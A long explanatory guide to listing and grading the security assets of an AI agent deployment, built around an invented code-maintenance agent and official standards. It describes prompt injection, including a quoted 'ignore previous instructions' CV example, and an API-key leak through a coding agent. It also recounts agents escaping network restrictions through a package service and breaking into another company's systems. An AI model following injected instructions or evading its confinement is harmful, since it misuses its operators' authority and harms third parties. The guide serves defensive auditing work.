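# Listing and auditing the security assets of an AI agent deployment

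## What an agent deployment is made of

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. Companies use agents for jobs such as answering support tickets, checking invoices or fixing bugs in code. An agent deployment consists of the language model, which is a program that continues text, and the ordinary computing around it: the code that runs the agent, the services through which it acts, passwords and keys, the machines it runs on, the instructions that staff write for it and the records of what it did. An attacker who cannot access the model may still steal a key, rewrite the instructions or delete the records.

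*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that every component of an agent system widens the attack surface, the set of points at which someone can try to get in. Anyone checking a deployment's security therefore needs a list of what it contains and a statement of what must stay true of each item.

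### An invented example

In this fictional deployment, a software company runs a code-maintenance agent. The agent reads issues, which are bug reports and requests that staff and customers can file. It also opens pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people can review before anyone merges them into the shared version.

The agent runs on a cluster, a group of machines managed by the open-source software Kubernetes. Operators declare which programs should be running, and Kubernetes assigns them to machines and starts or restarts them as needed. Each program is packaged with the libraries it needs in a container image. Every task gets its own copy of the agent, called a run, and up to 40 runs can be in progress at once.

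| Part | What it does | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls | The company |
| Model | Produces messages and tool calls | An outside provider |
| Gateway | Authorizes, forwards and logs tool calls | The company |
| Three tool servers | Offer actions on the issue tracker, the source repository and the cluster metrics | The company |
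| Secrets vault | Stores passwords and keys and hands them to programs | The company |
| Build pipeline | Turns source code into the agent's container image and publishes it | The company |
| Log store | Keeps the records of each run | The company |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, calls this arrangement an enterprise-managed agent. The company controls the running software, the credentials and the access rules, while the provider runs the model and processes the data the company sends it. Some companies let a provider run the harness too. The provider is then responsible for more of the security work, but the company still decides who may start the agent, which data it may see and what authority it has.

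### From issue to pull request

Suppose a customer reports that the company's date parser rejects 29 February. An engineer assigns the issue to the agent, and Kubernetes starts a run. The agent then works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the invented agent works the same way.

The harness first assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will receive. In Codex, the prompt consists of standing instructions, tool definitions and a description of the working environment, followed by the user's request. Each message has a role, which sets how much weight its content should have relative to other messages. The example agent's prompt contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of what the three tool servers can do, and the text of the customer's issue. The harness sends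 the prompt to the provider with the company's API key.

The model returns either a finished message or a tool call. A tool call is the name of a tool with arguments, for instance a request to read the parser's source file. The model only produces text, so other parts of the deployment have to open the file. The harness sends the call to the gateway, which identifies the calling program by its workload identity, a name for a running program that other systems can verify cryptographically. The gateway then checks the call against the tool policy, writes a record to the log store and passes the call to the repository's tool server. That server takes its credential from the vault, fetches the file and returns the contents. The harness appends them to the prompt and queries the model again.

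A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. This agent might check the cluster metrics to see how often the error occurs, write a fix, run the tests and call the tool that opens a pull request. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. By then the agent has already acted on the repository by opening the pull request, and a human reviewer takes over. The gateway's log shows what the agent attempted, but often only the harness's log, which can include the prompts and the model's replies, shows why.

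Every request to the provider repeats the whole conversation so far. Codex works this way mainly to keep each request self-contained, so that the provider need not store customers' data between requests. As a result, once the agent reads an issue or a file, its text is sent again with each later request and can influence each later choice of tool, at least until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

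Codex's sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a program can access, covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Similarly, in the example, a tight container around the run doesn't restrict what the repository's tool server does with its credential.

### How the agent's own software gets there

When a developer changes the harness's source code in the repository, the build pipeline combines the code with outside libraries, builds a container image and publishes it to a registry, a store from which the cluster downloads software. An operator then tells Kubernetes to use the new image, and every run after that starts from it.

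Configuration is often distributed separately from the software. The system prompt, the tool policy and the list of permitted tool servers may all be in files or settings that someone can edit without rebuilding the software. Bolin reports that Codex takes its standing instructions from a file if the user's configuration names one, and otherwise from text inside the software. Editing one line of a settings file is therefore enough to replace those instructions.

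Tool servers also have a supply chain, and they can change while the agent is running. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering tools to agents, and an MCP server can alter its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain a write action in an update, and advises companies to block the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

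A hostile issue affects the run that reads it, while a hostile change to the image affects every run that starts after the operator switches to the changed image. The tool-call logs would show only the effects of that change. If the repository that the agent maintains contains the harness's own code, a hostile issue could also lead the agent to propose a change to its own harness, and the pull request's reviewer would have to catch it before it reached production.

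### Asset, objective, threat and control

An asset is anything whose disclosure, alteration, misuse or loss would harm the deployment or those who depend on it. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines an asset more narrowly, as something the product's owner presumably values. The wider definition is better here because a customer may value their data in a log file more than the company does. The standard sorts harm mainly into unauthorized disclosure, modification and loss of use. The definition here also includes misuse because someone who steers an agent can use a key without seeing it.

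A security objective is a testable statement of what must stay true of an asset, such as who may read, change or use it. In Common Criteria, an objective is a statement of intent, and the precise requirements follow in a separate layer. A register with one line per asset has no room for both layers, so a test must be able to show that the objective itself is false. Each objective also gets a grade for how much a failure would matter.

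The *threat* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists about twenty definitions. The most convenient is a potential cause of unacceptable asset loss and its consequences. A threat doesn't have to involve an attacker. Common Criteria lists accidents, computer processes and well-meaning users who make errors among the possible sources. A control is anything that reduces the risk, such as a firewall or a guard at the door.

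Take the token with which the example's repository tool server writes to the repository.

- Asset: the token.
- Objective: only that tool server can read the token, and nobody can use it to change the main branch, the version of the code that the company ships.
- Threat: somebody files an issue whose text leads the agent to write straight to the main branch.
- Control: a rule in the repository that refuses such writes.

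If an administrator deletes the rule, the objective remains but the deployment no longer meets it. If the company instead issues a token that lacks the permission, only the control has changed. Common Criteria calls for owners to show that their controls are correct, meaning that they work as claimed, and sufficient, meaning that controls working as claimed would counter the threat. A test write that the repository refuses is good evidence that the rule works, but it does not show whether the same token could be used to switch the rule off. A control can also be an asset. The gateway is both, because anyone who rewrites its policy removes the protection from everything behind it.

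### Prompt injection

A bug report can make an agent write to the main branch through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV, and the model may comply. Databases have long had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database never executes the data. A language model can't enforce that separation, because its whole input is one sequence of tokens (roughly, word fragments) from which it predicts the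 next, and roles or labels in the prompt only make some outcomes more likely. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

This is why the text an agent reads affects the security of its credentials. The customer who filed the issue has no access to the repository, but the agent does, through the tool server. If hidden text in the issue steers the agent, the customer can use the repository token through it until the run ends, and the vault records a valid request from an authorized program. Security engineers call a privileged program that does an outsider's bidding a confused deputy, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool that a procurement agent uses, then exploits the agent's excessive privileges to alter contracts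 and approve payments while the audit logs continue to look legitimate.

Attackers can also reach an agent through text other than issues. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), an analysis of agents on Kubernetes, adds log lines from a program the attacker controls, annotations on cluster resources, and the descriptions that tool servers supply of their own tools. An auditor of the repository token therefore has to check both who can read the token and who can write to anything the agent reads.

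### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, argues that a deployment should treat the model the way an operating system treats any program. The model may request anything, but a separate mechanism decides what happens. The parts that must work correctly for this to hold are the trusted computing base. They include the policy, the mechanism that checks every action against it, and the underlying sandbox and operating system. In the example, these are chiefly the gateway, the vault, the repository's own access rules and Kubernetes. Podala Narasimha separates trusted from untrusted parts in nearly the same way, and counts the whole agent process, including the harness, as untrusted, on the assumption that a successful injection gives the attacker full control of the agent's later tool calls.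 The provider's API key then has to count as exposed too, because the harness sends it with every request.

Part of the argument is that researchers tried for years to make image classifiers robust against manipulated inputs, and attackers kept getting through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds the same pattern with language models. Another part is that the meaning of an instruction depends on context, and a model may act on it differently from one run to the next, whereas a fixed rule in a gateway gives the same result for the same call. The rule also applies whatever caused the bad request. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a lapsing subscription to a document-signing service and tries to renew it. No attacker is involved, and the vendor and the amount may both be within limits, but nobody authorized the agent to commit the company to a contract.

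The paper's evidence is an analysis of eleven real attacks on agents. In one, API keys left a developer's machine through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because a command that needed no human approval could send data out. The keys were the asset, and the unmet objective was to keep them on the machine. A more robust model might have refused, but a working limit on outgoing traffic would not have depended on the model's refusal. In all eleven cases, information flowed where it should not have. But the cases were selected and analyzed in hindsight, so they can't be used to estimate how often controls outside the model would stop attacks in general.

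In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents in internal training and evaluation, with some model-level safeguards switched off, got round their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No outside attacker directed them. Sceptics cite this as evidence that a capable enough agent will break out of whatever confines it. The paper attributes the escape to a gap in the restrictions, which covered direct connections but missed a service that could make requests on the agents' behalf. That explanation seems right, but it is only partly reassuring, because it shows how easily a team can leave such a service off the list of things to protect.

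Treating the model as untrusted also makes an agent less useful, though none of these works measures the loss. An agent that ignored every instruction in what it read could not learn a programming interface from its documentation. David C repeats a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the example agent would lose access to the cluster metrics and any private source code when it opened the customer's issue, and would therefore lose most of its ability to fix the bug.

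The example coding agent in OpenAI's guide may inspect code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but may not merge. The guide warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push staff towards less governed tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The invented company follows OpenAI's pattern, in which the agent proposes changes and a person merges them, so with 40 runs in progress much of the burden falls on the reviewers.

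## Finding every agent and everything it depends on

The invented company knows about the code-maintenance agent that its own engineers built, but it may not know about a coding assistant that a developer installed on a laptop or an agent that a supplier added to the issue tracker in an update. Either could have write access to the same repository. So the company first has to search for agents, then trace what each one depends on.

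### What to count

The search needs a boundary, and a good one is any agent that can read the company's data or act with its authority, whoever runs it. Under this rule, the inventory includes the supplier's agent in the issue tracker but not agents that the supplier uses only for its own bookkeeping. Searching only the company's cluster would be easy, but it would leave out both the laptop and the issue tracker.

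The company also needs a consistent rule for what counts as one agent, so that it can compare the results of different searches. All runs of the code-maintenance agent start from the same image, with the same instructions and permissions, so they count as one. A test copy with its own credential counts separately, because someone could steal or misuse that credential alone.

### Where to look

No single record covers every agent, so the company collects from several that different people or systems produce.

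| Source | Agents it tends to find | Agents it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity lists | Those with their own service account or role | Those that borrow a person's login or share an account |
| Gateway and network logs | Those that made calls during the period searched | Those that bypass the gateway, run rarely or run on a supplier's machines |
| Source repositories | Those whose code or settings someone committed | Those built in a web console or never committed |
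| Endpoint scans | Programs and settings files on company laptops | Those on personal devices or inside a browser |
| Billing | Paid model accounts and agent subscriptions | Free tiers, personal cards, features bundled into an existing license |
| Interviews | Those that staff remember and recognize as agents | Those that staff have forgotten or would rather not mention |

Agents on laptops are hard to find because they often act with the developer's own login. The identity list and the repository's history then show the developer. A network log may show calls to a model provider, but a chat window and an agent can use the same address, and the log may miss a laptop used at home. An endpoint scan can look for known agent programs and for the settings files that list their MCP servers. Interviews also help if staff don't expect to be punished for their answers.

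When a company buys software, the supplier may run both the harness and the model, so the agent's calls never cross the company's network. The invoice lists the product but probably not a newly added agent feature. However, the company can see the permissions it granted, such as the supplier's right to read issues or source code. It can list those permissions and ask each supplier which of its features use them to run agents.

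An agent can start sub-agents to do part of its work, and they may stop running before anyone checks for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for governing agents, includes a sample record in which a planning agent delegates to a summarizing agent for five minutes. A nightly scan would almost certainly miss that delegation. It makes more sense to register the parent's permission to create sub-agents, the templates it uses and the most authority it can pass on, and to log each sub-agent when it starts. In Sharma and Shah's record, each delegation includes its parent's identifier, so an investigator can trace the chain back.

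A security layer inside the agent's runtime can provide that log. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes such a layer for agent gateways built on the OpenClaw framework. It intercepts requests to create sub-agents and can block them if the session has shown too many suspicious signs. The same interception point could count sub-agents, though it may miss agents started outside the framework.

### Matching, owners and dependencies

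The same agent will turn up in several sources under different names. Matching entries by name is risky because attackers sometimes publish malicious tools or agents under names close to legitimate ones, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls squatting. A careless match could merge the impostor with the original. Workload identities, repository addresses and image digests (fingerprints computed from an image's contents) are better evidence, but they can also mislead. For example, if three agents share a key, a search by key will report only one agent. The company should keep the original findings beside the merged entry because it will need them to undo mistakes and to know which sources found which agents.

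Each agent then needs an owner, a named person who can stop it and is responsible for its permissions. The billing contact or the last developer to change the code is a good person to ask first but may not be the owner. If nobody claims an agent, the company can reduce its permissions and see whether anyone reports a problem. Deleting it immediately is riskier because it may do something important only at the end of each month.

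An engineer can find dependencies by starting from one run and working backwards. The code-maintenance agent's run depends on its container image, which in turn depends on the build pipeline and the key that signs the image. The run also depends on the three tool servers, each with its own image and credentials. Most of these dependencies have an administrative interface for changing them. The first entries might look like this.

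| Item | Location | Owner | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-maintenance agent | Company cluster | Head of developer tools | Image, system prompt, provider's API key, gateway, log store |
| Agent's container image | Company registry | Build engineer | Source code, libraries, build pipeline, signing key |
| Repository tool server | Company cluster | Repository administrator | Its own image, repository token, vault |
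| Issue-tracker agent | Supplier's cloud | Not yet known | Permission to read issues; the rest is for the supplier to disclose |

### Five published asset lists

Five 2026 papers on agent security each contain a ready-made list that would save some of this work. *SoK* (Dehghantanha) surveys attacks on agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi) surveys confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect running code and data from whoever operates the machine. The other three present Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes framework, Li's runtime layer, and Sharma and Shah's architecture.

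| Paper | Assets it lists | How it treats the software supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Dehghantanha | Sensitive data, credentials, underlying infrastructure, integrity of the agent's behavior | As an attack route and an attacker's goal |
| Forough and colleagues | Prompts and documents, model weights and adapters, runtime state and credentials, tool calls, messages between agents with their provenance and attestation evidence | As a threat that confidential computing does not address |
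| Podala Narasimha | Cluster workloads and configuration, credentials, confidential data, agent memory, audit trail | As a threat, with signed images and an internal registry among the controls |
| Li | Hidden instructions, permission to use tools, local control files, secrets, audit records and policy state | As out of scope beyond the system's own deployment |
| Sharma and Shah | Authority, intent, capability registry, policies, memory and credentials, runtime state, audit evidence | As a threat to the capability registry, with signed manifests among the controls |

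None of the five asset lists includes a signing key or a built container image. Only Sharma and Shah's list includes a registry, and that registry records which services can perform which tasks. It is not the one from which a cluster downloads its software.

Some entries come close. Model weights are artifacts too, and Podala Narasimha's "cluster workloads" presumably covers images once they are running. With a generous reading, a signing key could also count as a credential. But unlike an API key, which gives its holder access to a service, a signing key lets its holder make the cluster accept software as the company's own. An auditor who checks only what each credential can log in to would probably miss that risk.

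The omissions are odd because some of the papers' own controls depend on the missing items. Podala Narasimha wants the cluster to admit only tool servers that come from an internal registry and have validly signed images. Anyone who has the signing key and can write to the registry can defeat both checks. Sharma and Shah propose signed manifests to keep false services out of their capability registry, so that registry is only as safe as the signing keys.

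Each paper's list follows from its threat model, and the limits are mostly reasonable for that purpose. Forough and colleagues acknowledge theirs. Attestation, a hardware-backed proof of which code is running, can confirm that a machine started the expected software, but it will still succeed if someone put a backdoor in that software before the hardware measured it.

A company that uses one of these lists as a checklist can miss assets. Working through Li's five classes, the invented company would record its system prompt, tool permissions, settings files, secrets and logs. It could complete every line and still let any developer overwrite the agent's image in the registry. Combining all five lists would add a good deal, such as agent memory and messages between agents, but no signing key or container image. The company can find those by asking what each control relies on. For example, a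 signature check relies on the signing key, the cluster setting that specifies which keys to trust, and whoever can change that setting.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In 2021 the US Department of Commerce set out the minimum contents, which include each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies, and the list's author and date. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs for the affected images instead of asking every team.

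The two main formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM), SPDX and CycloneDX, have added fields for AI systems, including details of a model, its training and its datasets. An agent's behavior also depends on its system prompt, tool descriptions and tool policy, so a useful bill of materials for an agent must identify their versions too. Dehghantanha wants reports of agent security tests to include the agent's version, its tool manifests, and hashes (short fingerprints) of its prompts and policies, so that others can repeat the test. Those fields would make a good start for an agent's bill of materials.

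Sharma and Shah offer a format for part of this. Their capability manifest records a service's owner, version, protocols and regions, and whether it has side effects, such as changing data elsewhere. They acknowledge that a service may have side effects its manifest doesn't declare, and rely on monitoring and lower-level controls to detect them. The company therefore still has to test what the supplier declares in the manifest.

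SBOMs also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that tools and agents may load new packages while running, which a list made at build time can't include. Tool descriptions can change too. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway stores a hash of each tool's description when the company approves it, and rejects or quarantines the server if the description later changes.

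Even a current SBOM covers only part of the inventory. It lists what is in the image, but not the API key the agent fetches from the vault, the people who can edit the agent's prompt, or the clusters where the image runs. A separate provenance record describes how the image was built.

### What official texts ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorized roles. They want organizations to compare the registry periodically with the agents that are running, and to deny access to any agent or cryptographic key not in the registry. They don't specify how often to make the comparison. They also recommend a registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions. They refer buyers to software bill of materials (SBOM) guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

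I think the rule on denying access is the most useful of these, because it exposes gaps in the inventory. An unregistered agent stops working, and whoever relied on it has a reason to report it. But the rule works only where the company can tell the agent from its user. A laptop agent that presents an employee's token looks like the employee, whose identity is already on the list. The company should also check for registered agents that no longer run, since their credentials may still be valid.

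EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI from the European standards body ETSI, includes a principle on identifying, tracking and protecting assets. It requires developers, data custodians and system operators to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including the dependencies between them, so a list of agents without their dependencies would not be enough.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework's asset management outcomes include inventories of hardware, software, data, services and suppliers' services, along with a record of authorized network communication and data flows. For the example company, that record would include the transfer of the customer's issue to the model provider, which a list of machines and programs would not show.

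### Estimating how many agents are missing

Checking a sample of registered assets can show whether the entries are accurate, but not how many agents are missing from the register. Ecologists use capture-recapture to solve a similar problem when they count animals. In *Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns*, Lincoln (1930) estimated the number of ducks in North America from the proportion of banded birds among those that hunters shot.

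Suppose the company finds 60 agents in its gateway logs and 50 in its source repositories, and 40 of them appear in both. The repository search therefore found two thirds of the agents in the logs. If it also found two thirds of all the company's agents, the total is 75, because 50 is two thirds of 75.

Estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The company has seen 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different agents, so about five are missing. The numbers are small enough for chance to affect the estimate. A standard correction by Chapman (1951) gives almost the same estimated total, and the upper end of its 95 percent interval is about 81 agents.

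That interval accounts only for chance. The method also assumes that the set of agents stays the same between the two searches and that the company correctly identifies which agents appear in both. If it missed five of the matches, the overlap would fall to 35 and the estimate would rise to about 86. Mistaking different agents for the same one would lower the estimate.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the sources are independent, meaning that an agent found in one is no more likely to be in the second. Agents that the platform team deployed properly tend to have both committed code and gateway traffic, while an agent on a laptop may have neither. The overlap is then larger than it would be if the sources were independent, and the estimate is too low because the formula divides by the overlap.

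Suppose the company has 100 agents, 75 on its cluster and 25 on laptops, and neither search reaches the laptops. On the cluster, the logs show 80 percent of the agents (60) and the repositories show two thirds (50), independently of each other, so 40 agents appear in both. These are the same three figures as before, and the estimate is again 75, but both searches have now missed 30 agents instead of five, and the figures can't distinguish the two cases.

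The estimate may also be far too high when the two sources overlap little, as with cloud identity lists and laptop scans, which find mostly different agents. With no overlap, the formula gives no estimate.

The sources that are easiest to search probably tend to list the same well-run agents, so I would treat 75 as a minimum. The best check is to search a third source that covers different places. If a scan of laptops turns up 15 agents that neither of the first two searches found, the company has at least 85 and should keep looking.

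## Stating and grading the security objective of each asset

The company's inventory now lists a system prompt, a log store and a repository token, and someone has to decide what would count as a security failure for each. Outsiders could read the prompt without doing much damage, but anyone who could edit it could change what every new run does. For the log store, unauthorized reading is a bigger concern than editing, because the logs contain private source code and customers' bug reports.

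### Six properties to protect

Most security standards start from confidentiality, integrity and availability. The table paraphrases the definitions of these three in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, which takes them from US law. The definitions of authenticity, accountability and revocability are working definitions for the register.

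| Property | What must stay true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorized people and programs can read the asset | A customer who files an issue can't read private source code through the agent |
| Integrity | Nobody can change or destroy the asset without authorization | A developer can't edit the tool policy without its owner's approval |
| Availability | Authorized people and programs can use the asset when they need it | Tool servers can fetch their credentials from the vault without long delays |
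| Authenticity | A person, program or message really is the one it appears to be | The gateway accepts a call as the agent's only if the agent sent it |
| Accountability | Investigators can trace each action to whoever caused it | For every pull request, the company can name the run and the engineer who assigned the issue |
| Revocability | An authorized person can end access within a set time | The repository token stops working within five minutes of an administrator's request |

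In this scheme, destroying data, such as by erasing the logs, is a loss of integrity. An outage that makes the logs inaccessible for an afternoon is a loss of availability.

### Whether confidentiality, integrity and availability are enough

Suppose an attacker gains the right to start programs on the cluster and starts one under the account from which the code-maintenance agent gets its workload identity. The cluster issues the program a genuine identity, and the gateway accepts its calls, which the attacker uses to open pull requests. Nobody has copied a secret or altered a file, and the real agent keeps working, so an owner who checked the identity for disclosure, alteration and outage would find nothing wrong.

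The law behind FIPS 199 defines information security as protection from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. But none of the three losses that NIST defines is unauthorized use.

Defenders of the short list can reply that the harm is recorded under other assets in the register. Source code loses confidentiality if the intruder reads it, and integrity if a reviewer merges a bad pull request. NIST also counts authenticity and non-repudiation (being able to prove who did something) as parts of integrity, so a false caller is arguably already an integrity failure. The reply is fair, but classifying the harm this way helps the owner of the source code more than the owner of the identity, who has to notice the misuse and stop it.

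Longer lists have problems too. Forough and colleagues use nine security goals:

- confidentiality of inputs, of the model and of memory
- integrity of execution and of tool calls
- authenticity of messages
- provenance
- freshness, meaning that nobody has replayed old evidence or results
- resistance to side channels, such as timing differences that leak information

Five of these apply confidentiality or integrity to a particular asset, which a register already records in its own column. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) sets five objectives for agent systems: integrity of operations, policy enforcement, integrity of session state, accountability, and a rule that combined policies never grant more than each would alone. Neither list includes availability or revocability. Freshness comes close to revocability, since a system that rejects stale permissions will eventually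 reject a withdrawn one.

More properties also mean more work. A company with 200 assets would have to assign 600 grades for confidentiality, integrity and availability, but 1,200 for all six properties. Some of the extra grades would make little sense, such as one for the revocability of a cluster metric, and people would probably just enter a middling grade. NIST has kept its own list short. *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, sets accountability and authentication requirements that every system must meet, but doesn't grade these properties. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a NIST working draft, still has three objectives, though it would give more weight to the problems that a security failure causes for individuals.

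The best compromise is to grade confidentiality, integrity and availability for every asset, and to add authenticity, accountability or revocability only where the owner can describe a loss that the first three grades don't cover. Identities, tokens and delegated permissions usually need at least one of these additions. FIPS 199 lets agencies add their own designators, so this scheme stays compatible with it.

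### Deriving objectives from threats, policies and assumptions

Owners who write objectives from memory tend to list the controls they already have. Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) starts instead from a description of the security problem, which lists threats, policies and assumptions. A policy is a rule that the organization or a lawmaker imposes. An assumption is a condition in the product's surroundings that must hold for the product to work securely. Users of the standard then write objectives to address these entries, some for the product and some for its surroundings.

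Applied to the example's system prompt, the method might produce this.

| Entry | Objective |
|---|---|
| Threat: an outsider with a developer's stolen login edits the prompt | A run starts only with a prompt that two engineers have approved |
| Threat: an engineer deploys the test copy's prompt by mistake | A run starts only with a prompt that two engineers have approved |
| Policy: company rules forbid credentials in prompts | The release service rejects any prompt that contains a credential |
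| Assumption: cluster administrators do not abuse their access | The company vets its administrators and reviews their changes |

Every threat, policy and assumption in the table needs at least one objective, and every objective needs at least one threat, policy or assumption. Checking objectives back against threats exposes unnecessary work. For example, anyone who proposes encrypting the prompt has to name the threat this counters, and there may not be one if the company doesn't mind outsiders reading the prompt. Under Common Criteria, an assumption can be matched only with objectives for the operational environment.

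Whoever fills in the table also has to justify each answer, because the table alone doesn't show that the objectives would work. Common Criteria gives an easy example, in which the threat is that someone reads confidential information on its way from A to B and the objective is that the product keeps such information confidential. The objective for the stolen login is harder to justify. Approval by two engineers counters that threat only if one login can't give both approvals, and it fails if the attacker has stolen two logins. An objective can counter a threat without making the harm impossible, either by making it less likely or by limiting the damage through backups or early detection.

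The method's main weakness is that Common Criteria takes the description of the problem as given. If a team forgets a threat, the check will still succeed if all the other threats have objectives. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, for example, a team could have produced a complete table without listing the package service through which the agents escaped.

Evaluators also accept the assumptions without testing them. That makes sense for a firewall that thousands of buyers will install in networks the evaluators never see. But the invented company can inspect its own cluster, so it should test its assumptions wherever it can. It could start by counting the people who have administrator rights.

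### Grading the system prompt and the log store

FIPS 199 expresses the grades of a type of information as a security category, SC:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

Each impact is one of three levels.

| Level | Expected effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | Limited | The organization does its main work noticeably less well, or suffers minor damage or financial loss |
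| MODERATE | Serious | It does its main work significantly less well, suffers significant damage or loss, or people come to significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury |
| HIGH | Severe or catastrophic | It can't do some of its main work at all, suffers major damage or loss, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries |

A grader may also write NOT APPLICABLE, but only for confidentiality, as with the text of a public web page. NIST attaches no figures to "minor", "significant" and "major", so two managers could easily grade the same asset differently. A company can reduce this disagreement by setting its own thresholds, for example in days of lost work or in money.

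The levels describe how much harm a failure would cause. The company accounts for likelihood later, when it combines the grades with what it knows about threats and weaknesses.

The company grades the system prompt's confidentiality LOW because the prompt contains coding conventions and instructions for running tests, which would interest competitors only slightly. The grade depends on the rule against putting credentials in prompts, since a prompt containing a password would need at least the password's grade.

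Integrity is HIGH because a hostile edit would affect every run that starts afterwards and could lead the agent to propose flawed code that ends up in the product customers use. Dehghantanha likewise places the system prompt among the components whose compromise undermines the whole system's security. Reviewers might reject the flawed code, but the grade should reflect the harm if they don't. Otherwise the company could lower the grade because it trusts its reviewers, and later cut back on reviews because the grade is low.

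Availability is LOW, since engineers can fix bugs by hand until someone restores the file.

SC system prompt = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, LOW)}

The log store collects what all the runs have read, including private source code, customers' personal details and reports of security flaws the company hasn't fixed. An outsider could use those reports to attack the company's customers, so the store's confidentiality grade is HIGH.

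Integrity is MODERATE. Someone who altered the records could hide what a run did, and the investigation would take much longer. But the repository keeps its own history, so the company could still find out which code had changed. Availability is also MODERATE. An outage is usually a nuisance, but during an incident it might leave staff unable to tell which runs to stop.

SC log store = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

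FIPS 199 covers programs only indirectly, by assuming that the grades of the information on a system are an adequate worst case for the software that processes it. This assumption is doubtful for agents. The harness controls what the agent does, so altering it could do great damage even if all its code is public. The register therefore grades programs as separate assets. For password files and cryptographic key data, NIST requires protection that matches the most sensitive information on the system, so a key can inherit its grade from what it protects.

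### The high-water mark

To grade a whole system, NIST takes the highest level for each objective among all the types of information on it. This is called the high-water mark. If the system prompt and the log store were the only assets on a system, the result would be:

SC system = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

FIPS 200 then takes the highest of the three levels as the impact level of the system, which here is HIGH. Agencies use this level to choose one of three baseline sets of controls. NIST's reason for using the highest level is that the objectives depend on each other, and in most cases a failure of one eventually affects the others. For example, someone who steals an administrator's password can then change settings and shut systems down.

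The single level works for choosing a baseline, but it doesn't show which kind of protection each asset most needs. The system prompt and the log store would both be graded HIGH, although an auditor with limited time should check who can edit the prompt and who can read the logs. The company might also spend money on hiding the prompt, which would do little good. Because one HIGH makes the whole result HIGH, a large deployment will almost always be graded HIGH, and the grade will no longer help anyone set priorities. The register therefore keeps all three grades for each asset.

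### Turning a vague aim into a testable objective

The objective "protect the prompt" can't be tested because it doesn't specify what would count as failure. The grades show that the aim is mainly to prevent unauthorized changes. The owner then has to decide who may do what, under which conditions and within what time.

Common Criteria uses templates with gaps for a similar purpose. One template requires a product to detect when a certain number of failed login attempts occur, and the author replaces the gap with a number such as 3. Before that, two testers could disagree about whether a product had passed. A template for the register could be:

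*Only [who] can [action] the asset, and only if [condition]. If this fails, [person or program] must [response] within [time].*

The owner's first attempt might be that only the release service can change the production prompt. That turns out to be false, because cluster administrators can edit any setting by hand. The company can take that right away from them or admit it in the objective. It chooses to admit it:

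*Only the release service and the cluster administrators can change the production prompt. A run starts only if two engineers have approved that exact version. The on-call engineer receives an alert within five minutes of a change to any other version.*

An engineer can test this objective on a copy of the deployment. The engineer first tries to edit the prompt from a developer's account, which should fail. An administrator then changes one word by hand, tries to start a run and times the alert. If the run starts or the alert takes six minutes, the deployment doesn't meet the objective. The list of approved versions needs its own row in the register, because an administrator who could also edit that list could bypass the check.

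The time limit for the alert should depend on how soon the harm it is meant to prevent could happen. The alert matters most if the harness's check fails and runs start with the wrong prompt. If a run needs at least ten minutes to open its first pull request, an alert within five leaves about five minutes to stop the run. A one-day limit would be just as testable but almost useless, because the run could open a pull request long before the alert arrived.

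No finite set of tests could show that the agent never follows malicious instructions, so it is better to write an objective about the consequences, for example that no tool call from the agent can change the main branch.

### The register's columns

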